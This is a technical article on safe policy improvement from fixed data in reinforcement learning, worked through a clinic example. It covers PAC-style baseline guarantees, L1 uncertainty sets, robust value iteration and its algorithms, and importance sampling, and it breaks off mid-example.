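# Safe policy improvement from a fixed batch of data: robust baselines and L1 uncertainty sets

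## The problem: improving a policy when no more data can be collected

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The task is to use a fixed record of past decisions and their results to find a new decision rule that will, with high probability, do no worse than the rule behind the record, without trying the new rule out first. The problem arises where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where outcomes may take years to appear and a bad update therefore stays in force for a long time. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) adds that the people who must approve a change already have a system that works, and will not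 easily replace it with one that might do considerably worse.

### The model and the records

At a clinic that treats a recurring infection, a doctor notes the patient's condition at each visit, prescribes a treatment, and sees the result at the next visit. The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the patient's possible conditions), a set of actions (the treatments) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ at the next visit. It also has rewards, say 1 for every visit at which the patient is free of infection, and a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. If a patient's history matters, the state has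 to include it.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return in a model M is

ρ(π, M) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial state when actions follow π and transitions follow M. The M in the notation matters, because one policy has different returns in different models. The true model, M*, is unknown.

What the clinic does have is a data set D of transitions, each a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The doctors' prescribing habits produced it, and those habits are the baseline policy, π_b. (If nobody ever wrote them down, an analyst can estimate them from the same records.) Write N(s, a) for the number of times treatment a appears in state s, and N(s, a, s′) for the number of those cases that led to s′. The natural estimate of the transition probabilities is the observed frequency:

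P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

These frequencies and the average observed rewards make up the estimated MDP, M̂, the model under which the data are most likely. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) points out that any such estimate carries a risk of statistical error. The obvious approach is to ignore that risk and compute the policy with the highest return in M̂. Laroche and colleagues call this "Basic RL".

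### Why the best policy in the estimated model can be a bad one

In a simplified version of the clinic example, the doctor makes a single decision. The patient has the infection, the doctor prescribes one treatment, and the reward is 1 if the infection clears and 0 otherwise, so a policy's return is its success rate. The usual treatment has a true success rate of 60%. There are also fifty rare treatments (odd doses, unusual combinations), each with a true success rate of 30%. The records cover 2,000 patients, of whom 1,850 received the usual treatment and three received each of the rare ones. The baseline's true success rate is therefore 0.925 × 60% + 0.075 × 30%, or about 58%.

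The estimate for the usual treatment will be good, with a standard error of about one percentage point. For a rare treatment, the chance of three successes out of three is 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that at least one of the fifty shows such a record is

1 − 0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 75%.

In M̂ that treatment never fails. The optimiser picks it, predicts a success rate of 100%, and delivers 30%.

In the remaining quarter of cases, some rare treatment almost always still looks better than the best one, because two successes out of three make 67%, which also beats 60%. The chance that none of the fifty reaches even two successes is about five in a million. So the optimiser almost always picks a rare treatment over the best one, although each estimate in M̂, taken alone, is unbiased. This happens because the optimiser selects the highest of fifty noisy estimates, which nearly always has a large upward error.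 A big data set doesn't prevent this if, as here, it contains too few records of the rare treatments. With thirty records for each rare treatment instead of three, the chance that any of them shows a success rate above 60% drops below 1%.

A learner that could keep experimenting would soon correct this overestimate by prescribing the treatment, observing failures, and lowering its estimate. Some online algorithms seek out rarely tried actions for this reason. With a fixed data set, the first correction comes only after the policy has been deployed and patients have been harmed.

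Longer sequences of decisions make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning algorithms compute the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, a step called a Bellman backup. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that value estimates for weakly represented actions rest on extrapolation, and that their errors can spread through these backups. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the clinic has an earlier visit at which it could treat or wait. Waiting leaves the patient infected and has a true value of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Because the model overrates the treatment, it values waiting at 0.95, which makes waiting look almost harmless.

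### The guarantee

Safe policy improvement asks for an algorithm whose output avoids this kind of accident with a stated probability. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives the condition in the form that has become usual:

Pr(ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here π is the policy that the algorithm returns, so it depends on the data. Both returns refer to the true model M*, which makes the condition hard to establish because the analyst can compute ρ(π, M̂) exactly but cannot compute ρ(π, M*). ζ is the tolerated loss against the baseline, in units of return, which *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls the admissible performance loss. δ is the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. For the clinic, ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 would mean that, with probability at least 95%, the new policy cures at least about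 56% of patients. The term "improvement" is used loosely, since a policy slightly worse than the baseline still passes when ζ is above zero.

This form of guarantee comes from computational learning theory, where it is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to 1 − δ and "approximately" to ζ. But PAC guarantees in reinforcement learning usually compare the policy with the optimal one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses a definition in which, after a specified number of episodes, an algorithm must output a policy whose value is within ε of the optimal policy's, with probability at least 1 − δ.

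The optimal-policy promise is the stronger of the two. The best policy is at least as good as the baseline, so any policy within ζ of the best is at most ζ worse than the baseline. A policy that meets the baseline promise, however, can be far from the best. If a fifty-first treatment would cure 90% of patients but no doctor at the clinic has ever prescribed it, nothing in D distinguishes it from a useless one. No algorithm can then guarantee a near-optimal policy from these records, however many more of the same sort the clinic adds. Steier treats this lack of coverage as the binding constraint on learning from fixed data. The baseline promise can still be met, because the actions in the records are by construction the baseline's own.

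### Two readings of "with probability 1 − δ"

The guarantee contains a probability, but the formula does not specify what is random. Petrik and Russell (2019) describe the two possible interpretations in *Beyond Confidence Regions*.

In the frequentist reading, the model M* is fixed and the data set is random. If the same clinic repeatedly collected 2,000 records and ran the algorithm on each collection, the returned policy may fall short by more than ζ in at most a share δ of the runs. Experimenters can check this in simulation. Laroche and colleagues generated a data set, trained a policy on it and computed the policy's performance in the true environment, repeating this cycle 100,000 times. By this standard, optimising M̂ in the fifty-treatments example fails on nearly every data set.

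The Bayesian reading fixes the data and makes the model random. The analyst starts with a prior over models, updates it on D, and calculates what share of the posterior satisfies the inequality. The two readings can disagree sharply. If a rare treatment has three successes out of three, a uniform prior on its success rate gives a posterior probability of 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, that it beats 60%. An analyst who accepts δ = 0.2 would switch to it, even though every such switch in this clinic halves the cure rate. With a prior centred on 30% and weighted as ten earlier trials, the probability falls from 87% to 16%, so the Bayesian guarantee depends heavily on the prior. A hierarchical prior, which assumes that the success rates of the fifty rare treatments come from a common distribution, would do much better here, since about 105 of their 150 records are failures.

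The best-known Bayesian formulation is older than the name "safe policy improvement". Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed to choose the policy by the return that it reaches in all but the worst few per cent of plausible models. Their percentile criterion is

maximise y over all policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr(ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

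with M drawn from the posterior distribution. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show the link with finance: the largest such y is the "value at risk" of the return at level δ.

The clinic example shows how the criterion works when we compare only policies that always prescribe the same treatment. With a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, the rare treatment, which succeeded three times out of three, has y = 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. The usual treatment, with 1,850 records, has a y of about 58%, so it ranks higher. At δ = 0.2, the rare treatment ranks higher, with 67% against 59%. Scarce data therefore lower a treatment's score, and they lower it more when the analyst demands more confidence.

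Delage and Mannor's criterion concerns the return itself, with no baseline. Laroche and colleagues adapt it to safe improvement by maximising the average return over the posterior, subject to Pr(ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | D) ≥ 1 − δ. The difference matters when every policy does badly in a model. If the infection is hard to cure with any treatment, every policy's absolute return drops, but the comparison with the doctors may not change.

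Neither version is easy to compute. For general uncertainty the percentile problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, with a Gaussian prior, the problem reduces to a form that standard solvers handle efficiently. For uncertain transitions, it describes an approximation by Delage and Mannor whose error shrinks with the square root of the smallest count over all states and actions. The error can therefore be large for a clinic where that count is three. Letting δ go to zero does not help either, because the usual Dirichlet prior rules out no transition distribution, and the worst case becomes unrealistically bad whatever the data. Most later work therefore takes the worst case over a limited set of models near M̂, often one that bounds the L1 distance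 from the observed frequencies.

That work does not always distinguish the Bayesian reading from the frequentist one. Laroche and colleagues describe their bounds as Bayesian, but the bounds rest on a type of concentration inequality that Petrik and Russell class as frequentist. It is worth checking whether the probability in any particular theorem is over the data or the model.

### What "safe" means, and what it leaves out

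Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning and list several unrelated uses, from safely interrupting a running system to exploring hazardous surroundings. In safe policy improvement, it means only that the new policy's return is unlikely to fall more than ζ below the baseline's. Simão therefore treats safety as reliability, separate from avoiding harmful outcomes.

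The return is an expectation, so the guarantee covers the average patient. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes uncertainty within a known model, where the same treatment cures one patient but not another, from uncertainty about which model is true. The guarantee limits only the second kind, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce results that vary widely from patient to patient.

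The return also measures only what the reward counts. Suppose a new treatment cures 65% of patients and gives 2% a dangerous reaction. If the reward counts only cures, the treatment is a safe improvement in the technical sense. Even if the reward penalizes reactions, enough extra cures can outweigh the penalty. Forbidding certain states outright requires a separate mechanism, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one attempt to provide it.

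The guarantee has another gap. An algorithm that ignores the data and returns π_b satisfies the condition with certainty, for any ζ ≥ 0 and any δ. This makes π_b a useful fallback, and *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) bases its safety proof on it. The optimiser can always choose the baseline, so the best worst-case improvement is never negative. But because returning π_b is always safe, every result in the field also has to be judged by how much the algorithm improves on it. The clinic's records, for example, support giving everybody the usual treatment, which would raise the success rate from about 58% to 60%, and an algorithm that is too cautious would miss this improvement.

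A fair evaluation has to count missed improvements as well as mistakes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports three figures for each method: the average gain in value, the mistake rate (how often the method returns a policy worse than the baseline) and the improvement rate (how often it returns a strictly better one). Always returning the baseline scores zero on all three. Optimising M̂ in the clinic has a mistake rate of almost 100%. Methods between these extremes usually have a setting that trades mistakes against missed improvements. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024), this setting is the number of records an action needs before the algorithm may prefer it to the baseline's choice. Lowering this threshold allows larger gains but gives less confidence that the new policy is an improvement.

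## From counts to L1-MDPs: robust models built from data

An optimiser that treats M̂ as exact gives a frequency estimated from three records the same weight as one estimated from 1,850. Robust methods attach a margin of error to each estimate, wider where there are fewer records, and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the models within those margins. The margin is usually measured in L1 distance, which is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities.

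Suppose the records show that 20% of treated patients go to hospital, 50% stay infected and 30% are cured, while the true shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. A tenth of the patients are in the wrong category, and each counts twice, once in the category they are missing from and once in the one they were wrongly added to. The misplaced probability is therefore half the L1 distance. The largest possible distance is 2, which occurs when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

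### How far the frequencies can lie from the truth

Weissman and four co-authors bounded this distance in 2003, in a technical report for Hewlett-Packard Labs. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* uses their result in this form:

Pr(‖P*(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2).

N is the number of times the pair (s, a) was observed, and |S| is the number of states. The exponential shrinks quickly as N grows, but the factor in front of it is very large when there are many states.

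That factor comes from counting subsets. If the frequencies are at L1 distance ε or more from the true probabilities, then they overstate the total probability of some set B of next states by at least ε/2, namely the set of all states whose frequency came out too high. For one set B chosen in advance, P̂(B) is the average of N yes-or-no observations. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for such averages, limits the chance of an excess of at least ε/2 to exp(−2N(ε/2)²) = exp(−Nε²/2). But B depends on the data, so the proof has to cover every possible set. It uses a union bound, which holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. A collection of |S| states has 2^|S| subsets, but the empty set and the full set can't be wrong, since their probabilities are always 0 and 1, which leaves 2^|S| − 2.

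A second union bound extends the result from one state-action pair to the whole model. There are |S||A| pairs, so each may fail with probability δ/(|S||A|). Dropping the −2 for simplicity, setting 2^|S| · exp(−Nε²/2) equal to that allowance and solving for ε gives the radius

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log(|S||A| 2^|S| / δ) ),

with the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated distribution in the model is then within its own radius of the true one.

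Take a model with three states (in hospital, infected, cured), two actions (treat, wait) and δ = 0.1. The logarithm is log(3 · 2 · 8 / 0.1) = log 480 ≈ 6.17. A radius of 0.4 requires

N = 2 · 6.17 / 0.4² ≈ 77.2,

so 78 observations of the pair are enough. They leave up to 20% of the probability misplaced, which is not very precise for 78 patients. Halving the radius to 0.2 takes four times as many, 309. With only three observations the radius comes to 2.03. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so the bound excludes nothing, and the three records might as well not exist.

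In larger models, the 2^|S| term dominates. Its logarithm is about 0.69|S|, so the number of observations needed for each pair grows in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states and two actions, a radius of 0.4 takes 962 observations of every pair, and the 2^|S| term accounts for 90% of that. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect. In the three-state model, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 only raises the requirement from 78 to 106. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to derive a tighter L1 bound for distributions over many outcomes, and later work on safe policy improvement found ways to avoid the 2^|S| term.

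This guarantee is frequentist, since its probability is over the data. Its derivation treats N(s, a) as fixed in advance, but in recorded trajectories the count is random. A union bound over the possible counts fixes this but adds another logarithmic term. A worse problem arises if the doctors choose treatments based on something the recorded state omits, such as how ill a patient looks. The patients who received a treatment are then not a representative sample of all patients in that state, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the bias.

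### The set of plausible models

The radii define a set of models. In the definition that Suilen and colleagues give, an L1-MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but in place of exact transition probabilities it has a centre P̃ and a distance d(s, a) for every pair. It stands for all MDPs that satisfy

Σ_{s′} |P(s′ | s, a) − P̃(s′ | s, a)| ≤ d(s, a) at every state-action pair.

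If an analyst takes the observed frequencies P̂ as the centre and the radii e(s, a) as the distances, the set contains the true model M* with probability at least 1 − δ. (This assumes that the rewards are known. Estimated rewards need margins of their own.)

The clinic with fifty rare treatments and one usual treatment has 51 treatments and two outcomes, so at δ = 0.05 the logarithm is log(51 · 4 / 0.05) ≈ 8.3. A rare treatment with three records has a radius of 2.35, and its worst plausible cure rate is zero even if all three patients recovered. The usual treatment, with 1,850 records, has a radius of 0.095. Half of that is just under five percentage points, so its worst plausible cure rate is about 55%. A planner who ranks treatments by their worst case therefore picks the usual treatment.

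The same uncertainty set can also be used to encourage exploration. Strehl and Littman (2008) studied learners that can still experiment and that judge each action by the best model in the set. Under that rule, a rare treatment with three records is assigned a cure rate of 100%. The learner therefore tries it, and the new records either confirm the high value or shrink the set's radius until the treatment no longer looks best. With a fixed data set, the learner can't collect new records, so the same optimism would lead it to choose treatments whose high values rest on little data, which is the error robust methods are meant to prevent.

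An older alternative is the interval MDP, which puts a lower and an upper bound on each individual transition probability. In the definition of Suilen and colleagues, a transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero, so that all models in the set have the same possible transitions. Objectives without discounting often need this condition, and discounted returns do not. The difference from an L1-MDP lies in how errors combine. Take four successors with an estimated probability of 0.25 each. If every probability may be off by 0.2, the worst case can raise two of them and lower the other two, which misplaces 0.4 in all. An L1 radius of 0.4 also lets a single probability be off by 0.2, but then it has used up the whole allowance. (With three successors or fewer, the two sets coincide.)

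Whether the L1 set or a set of separate intervals for each transition is better depends on how widely the transitions spread. With 100 states, two actions, δ = 0.1 and 962 observations per state-action pair, the L1 radius is 0.4, while Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all 20,000 transitions gives intervals of ±0.082. If the estimated distribution is uniform, the intervals allow each successor's probability to be anything from 0 to 0.092, so the worst case can put all the probability on the eleven worst states. The L1 set allows only 0.2 of the probability to move. If the observations are split evenly between two successors, however, the intervals allow at most 0.082 to move from each, or 0.164 in total, which is less than the L1 set's 0.2.

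### Planning against the worst model

In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui worked out how to plan with such sets. Their method changes one step of value iteration, a standard algorithm for MDPs that starts from a guess V(s) for the value of each state and repeats the Bellman backup until the values settle. Robust value iteration puts a minimisation inside the backup:

V(s) ← max_a { R(s, a) + γ · min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_{s′} P(s′) V(s′) }.

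Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions within d(s, a) of the centre. The literature describes the calculation as a game in which an agent picks the action, then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the distribution in 𝒫(s, a) that is worst for the agent.

The iteration converges much as it does without the minimisation. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, restate that each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values approach a unique limit. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes about 90 sweeps when γ = 0.95 and about 920 when γ = 0.995.

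If the set contains M*, a policy's robust value is a lower bound on its true return. This holds for all policies at once, because whether M* lies in the set does not depend on the policy. The optimiser can therefore compare millions of candidates without invalidating the bound, whereas in M̂ comparing many candidates led to the bad choice. However, the bound applies to a policy's return rather than its improvement over π_b, so the policy with the highest robust value may still be worse than π_b in the true model.

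The backup finds the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. This is valid only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the distribution chosen at one pair doesn't limit the choice at any other. An L1-MDP is rectangular because each radius constrains only one distribution. A set loses this property when one unknown quantity affects several transitions. For example, the share of resistant bacteria in the clinic's town may determine the success of several treatments, so that drug B works in any model where drug A fails.

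A weaker condition allows links between the actions available in the same state, but not between states. Such sets are called s-rectangular, and the stricter kind (s, a)-rectangular. Suilen and colleagues show how the difference affects the worst case, using an example with two actions and one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A high probability is bad for one action and equally good for the other. If the probability can differ depending on which action the agent takes, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 55. If the same probability must apply to both actions, an agent that tosses a fair coin between them has an expected reward of 75 whatever the probability is. Randomising helps here because no single value of the probability is bad for both actions.

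Giving up rectangularity makes robust MDPs much harder to solve. Suilen and colleagues report results by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem for discounted rewards. With convex sets, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time in both rectangular cases but is NP-hard without rectangularity. An (s, a)-rectangular set always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, an s-rectangular set may require a randomised policy, and a non-rectangular set may require one that remembers the whole history. Most work on safe policy improvement accepts (s, a)-rectangularity, the stricter condition, although Ho and colleagues consider that it gives nature too much power and often makes policies overly conservative.

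### Whether the worst case may change over time

The true model M* is fixed, so a patient who returns to the same state and receives the same treatment faces the same probabilities as before. The backup in value iteration instead lets nature choose new probabilities at every step. Iyengar called the fixed version static uncertainty and the changing version dynamic uncertainty. He proved that for (s, a)-rectangular sets the two give the same robust value when both players use stationary policies, so in that case the backup makes the worst case no harsher than the definition requires.

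This is because, once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary discounted MDP in which it chooses distributions from the sets 𝒫(s, a) to minimize the agent's return. Such an MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every time it reaches a given state. Nature therefore gains nothing by varying its choice of distribution for a given s and a, and keeping those choices constant amounts to fixing one model in the set. Ho and colleagues build the same auxiliary MDP to evaluate policies.

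The argument fails when choices at different pairs are linked. Suppose one unknown probability x, between 0.2 and 0.8, governs two successive steps, and the expected rewards are 1 − x at the first step and x at the second. For any fixed x, the undiscounted total is 1. If x may change between the steps, the worst case is x = 0.8 and then x = 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Robust value iteration on the separate intervals would return 0.4, although every model in the set gives 1.

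### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

The remaining step, the inner minimisation, is a linear program, but a much simpler method solves it. The three-state model can serve as an example, with current values of 0 for a patient in hospital, 5 for one who is still infected and 10 for one who is cured. The estimated probabilities after treatment are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), in that order, and the radius is 0.4. The algorithm that Suilen and colleagues set out works as follows.

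1. Sort the successor states by value, lowest first: hospital, infected, cured.
2. Add half the radius to the probability of the lowest state, without going above 1. Hospital rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the total is now 1.2.
3. Remove the surplus of 0.2, starting from the highest state and never going below zero. Cured falls from 0.3 to 0.1.
4. Stop when the total is 1 again.

The worst distribution is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). It lowers the expected value from 0.2 · 0 + 0.5 · 5 + 0.3 · 10 = 5.5 to 0.4 · 0 + 0.5 · 5 + 0.1 · 10 = 3.5.

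No other distribution within the radius has a lower mean. Moving a small amount of probability from one state to another lowers the mean by that amount times the difference in value, and the difference is largest between the highest-value state and the lowest. The radius allows a total move of 0.2, so the mean falls most when all 0.2 moves between those two states. For an optimistic learner, the same procedure works with the order reversed. A similar algorithm for interval MDPs first gives each state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability from the worst state upwards, filling each to its upper bound.

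The example also gives a general formula. If nature moves d/2 from the highest-valued state to the lowest-valued one, then

worst-case mean = mean − (d/2) · (highest value − lowest value).

Here this equals 5.5 − 0.2 · 10 = 3.5. In this form, robustness is a penalty on each action. With the radius from Weissman's inequality, the penalty shrinks like 1/√N, so an action needs either many records or a large estimated advantage before the planner prefers it.

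The formula holds only while the highest-valued state has probability of at least d/2. If the radius in the example rises to 1, nature may move 0.5, but the cured state has only 0.3. Nature takes all of that and the other 0.2 from the infected state, where each unit moved lowers the mean by 5 instead of 10. The result is (0.7, 0.3, 0), with a mean of 1.5, while the formula gives 0.5. At a radius of 1.6, all the probability is on the hospital state and the true worst case is 0, but the formula gives −2.5, which is below the value of any state in the model. When the formula is wrong, it is always too low, because moving a unit of probability can't lower the mean by more than the full range of values. A planner who uses the formula everywhere is therefore still safe, but more cautious than the set requires.

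The lowest-valued state may never have followed the action in the data. With a radius of 0.4, the L1 set includes a model in which 20% of treated patients go to hospital, even if none of the 78 recorded patients did. This can greatly reduce the robust return over a long horizon. Suppose that under some policy every recorded patient stays healthy and earns a reward of 1 per visit, so that with γ = 0.95 the estimated return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the model also contains an absorbing state with value 0, the worst-case model with the same radius sends a fifth of the remaining healthy patients there at each step. The robust return is then 1/(1 − 0.95 · 0.8), or about 4.2.

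In their experiments, Ho and colleagues avoid such results by allowing only successors with a positive estimated probability. This makes the policies less conservative but weakens the statistical guarantee. An outcome absent from 78 records may still occur, and if it does, the restricted set doesn't contain M*. The restriction is sound where outside knowledge rules the transition out.

### The cost of solving an L1-MDP

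Robust value iteration solves one inner problem for every state and action in every sweep, so the time each problem takes largely determines how large a model is practical. Ho and colleagues put the worst-case time for a general linear-programming solver at about |S|^4.5 per problem. A method based on sorting takes |S| log |S|, which is nearly as fast as the ordinary backup. Iyengar's 2005 method achieved this speed for plain L1 sets. Ho and colleagues extended it to weighted L1 distances, in which an error uses more of the allowance at some successor states than at others, and to s-rectangular sets, for which they knew of no earlier specialised algorithm.

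Their homotopy method starts from a radius of zero, where the worst distribution is the centre, and follows the solution as the radius grows. At each step, probability moves from one donor state to one receiver state, and all other probabilities stay fixed. In the example above, the cured state is the donor until the radius reaches 0.6, and the mean falls by 5 for each unit of radius. The infected state is then the donor, and the mean falls by 2.5 per unit until the radius reaches 1.6, when no probability is left to move. With unequal weights, different states may act as receivers, and one state can be a donor more than once. While the donor gives up part of its estimated probability, the mean changes at the rate (receiver's value − donor's value) / (sum of their two weights). If the donor is passing on probability that it received earlier, the divisor is the receiver's weight minus the donor's.

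In the s-rectangular version, nature has a single allowance to divide among all the actions in a state. Ho and colleagues solve it by bisection. For each guess u, they use the homotopy paths to find, for each action, the smallest radius at which nature can lower that action's value to u. If these radii add up to no more than the allowance, nature can keep the agent's value at or below u, so the next guess is lower. Otherwise, the next guess is higher.

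They timed both methods against Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on an inventory problem with many actions and a cart-pole balancing problem with only two. The table gives the time in seconds for 200 sweeps with equal weights.

| Problem | States | Gurobi, (s, a)-rectangular | Homotopy | Gurobi, s-rectangular | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | 13.96 | 0.02 | 24.67 | 0.06 |
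| Inventory | 500 | 583.20 | 0.36 | 1,715.94 | 19.65 |
| Inventory | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 20.00 | over 10,000 | 51.97 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 9.50 | 0.18 | 19.85 | 1.94 |
| Cart-pole | 4,000 | 23.39 | 1.91 | 23.29 | 1.76 |

The speedup is about 1,600-fold for the inventory problem with 500 states, but only about twelvefold for the largest cart-pole model, where each state has few successors and the linear programs are small. Unequal weights also reduce the speedup. With 500 inventory states, the homotopy method then takes 20.69 seconds and Gurobi takes 440.35. In the table, the homotopy time grows 55-fold between 500 and 1,000 inventory states, which is odd because doubling the numbers of states and actions should mean only about nine times as much work.

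Ho and colleagues also reduce the number of time-consuming sweeps. Their partial policy iteration alternates between improving a policy and evaluating it against the worst case, with an evaluation tolerance that starts loose and tightens each round. On the 500-state inventory problem it took 0.14 seconds, compared with 1.39 for robust value iteration using the same fast inner method. They report a combined speedup of up to four orders of magnitude over value iteration with a commercial solver, which matches the product of the two speedups on this problem (1,600 × 10). An earlier scheme, robust modified policy iteration, took only 0.06 seconds on this problem, but it works only for (s, a)-rectangular sets and was slower than partial policy iteration on most of the other problems.

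### Exact solutions and the 2026 proof

These methods approximate the robust value to any chosen accuracy. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* that a strongly polynomial algorithm can compute it exactly for L1-robust MDPs with (s, a)-rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor. The number of arithmetic operations such an algorithm needs is polynomial in the size of the model and does not depend on how many digits the model's probabilities have.

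The algorithm is policy iteration on two levels. The outer level improves the agent's policy. For each policy, the inner level finds nature's best reply, by policy iteration over nature's choices. With n states and m actions, the outer level needs on the order of

n · m · log(1 − γ) / log γ

iterations. The last factor explains the proviso about the discount factor: it is about 58 at γ = 0.95 and about 1,057 at γ = 0.995. The proof shows that whenever the policy is not yet optimal, the iteration permanently discards at least one state-action pair within a fixed number of rounds, and there are only nm pairs to discard. This part works for any closed and bounded set of distributions.

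The inner level is harder to bound because nature chooses from a continuum. Its best reply always lies at a corner of the set, but an L1 set can have exponentially many corners, since each may take probability from a different group of donor states. Discarding corners one by one could take exponentially long. Asadi and colleagues instead track the gaps between the probability nature has so far put on the most damaging successors and the optimal amount. They show that the most harmful of these gaps must halve within a fixed number of iterations.

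The sorting procedure then limits how often a gap can halve. Except for at most one probability that absorbs the remainder, every probability it returns is 0, 1, the centre's value, or that value shifted by half the radius. Sums of such numbers can have only about n log n different orders of magnitude. There are at most n² gaps, so for a fixed γ the inner level takes on the order of n³ log² n iterations.

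Asadi and colleagues ran the algorithm in exact fractions on five test problems with up to 256 states, and the iteration counts were far below the bound. On four standard problems, including grid navigation and inventory control, the counts stayed in the low double digits. On the fifth, a chain they designed to be slow, the number of outer iterations grew in proportion to the number of states. Nobody has yet proved a lower bound for the robust case, so the true worst case could be much better than n³ log² n.

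The result depends on the shape of the set. For the L_p distance with any integer p > 1, including Euclidean distance (p = 2), Asadi and colleagues proved that solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as comparing a sum of p-th roots of integers with a given whole number. For square roots, this comparison has been an open problem since 1976 and is not even known to be in NP. The roots appear because the largest shift in the mean that nature can achieve within an L_p ball is a norm of the values, which involves fractional powers. With L1 sets, the calculation needs only addition and subtraction, so rational inputs give rational answers. The hardness result does not rule out a fast exact algorithm for Euclidean sets, but finding one would also settle the square-root problem. Approximate solutions are still available for all these sets.

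Ten years earlier, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* had described L1-robust MDPs as solvable in "(strongly) polynomial time". It cited Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2013), who proved this for two-player games in which the players take turns and each has a finite list of actions. A robust MDP becomes such a game if nature chooses among the corners of its uncertainty sets. When every radius is too small for any successor's probability to reach zero, each corner moves probability equal to half the radius from one state to another, so a set has at most n(n − 1) corners and the 2013 theorem is enough. With scarce data, the radii are large, the number of corners can become exponential, and the 2013 bound grows with it. Asadi and colleagues accordingly present their L1 result as new and list only the L∞ distance, which limits the largest single error, as solved before.

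Little in the 2016 paper depends on the stronger claim, since robust value iteration gives a good approximation with modest computation. The paper also relies on the L1 case only when the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, because the general problem of comparing two policies inside the same uncertain model is NP-hard even for rectangular L1 sets.

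## Testing a candidate policy by importance sampling, 2015

An analyst can also check a new policy without modelling the transitions. If the records contain enough patients whose treatment matched what the new policy would have prescribed, their results show how well it would have done. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The user supplies a performance level ρ₋ that a new policy must reach, normally the baseline's return, and a tolerated error probability δ. The algorithm works on trajectories, each the record of one patient from the first visit to the last.

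1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Reweight the test trajectories to estimate the candidate's return.
4. Compute a lower bound on that return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
5. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in force.

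The algorithm then returns a policy whose return is below ρ₋ with probability at most δ. If ρ₋ equals ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ, this is the guarantee of safe policy improvement. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to an estimate of the baseline's return. If such an estimate is too low, a policy slightly worse than the baseline can pass the test.

### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. For a trajectory τ of T steps, the estimate of the new policy's return is

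ρ̂(π | τ) = R(τ) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

R(τ) is the return of that trajectory, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The product is the importance weight, which measures how many times more likely the trajectory is under the new policy than under the old. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio, and the method does not need to estimate them.

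Suppose every patient makes two visits, and at each visit the doctors choose drug A or drug B by tossing a fair coin. The reward is 1 if the infection is gone at the end. The candidate policy prescribes B with probability 0.8.

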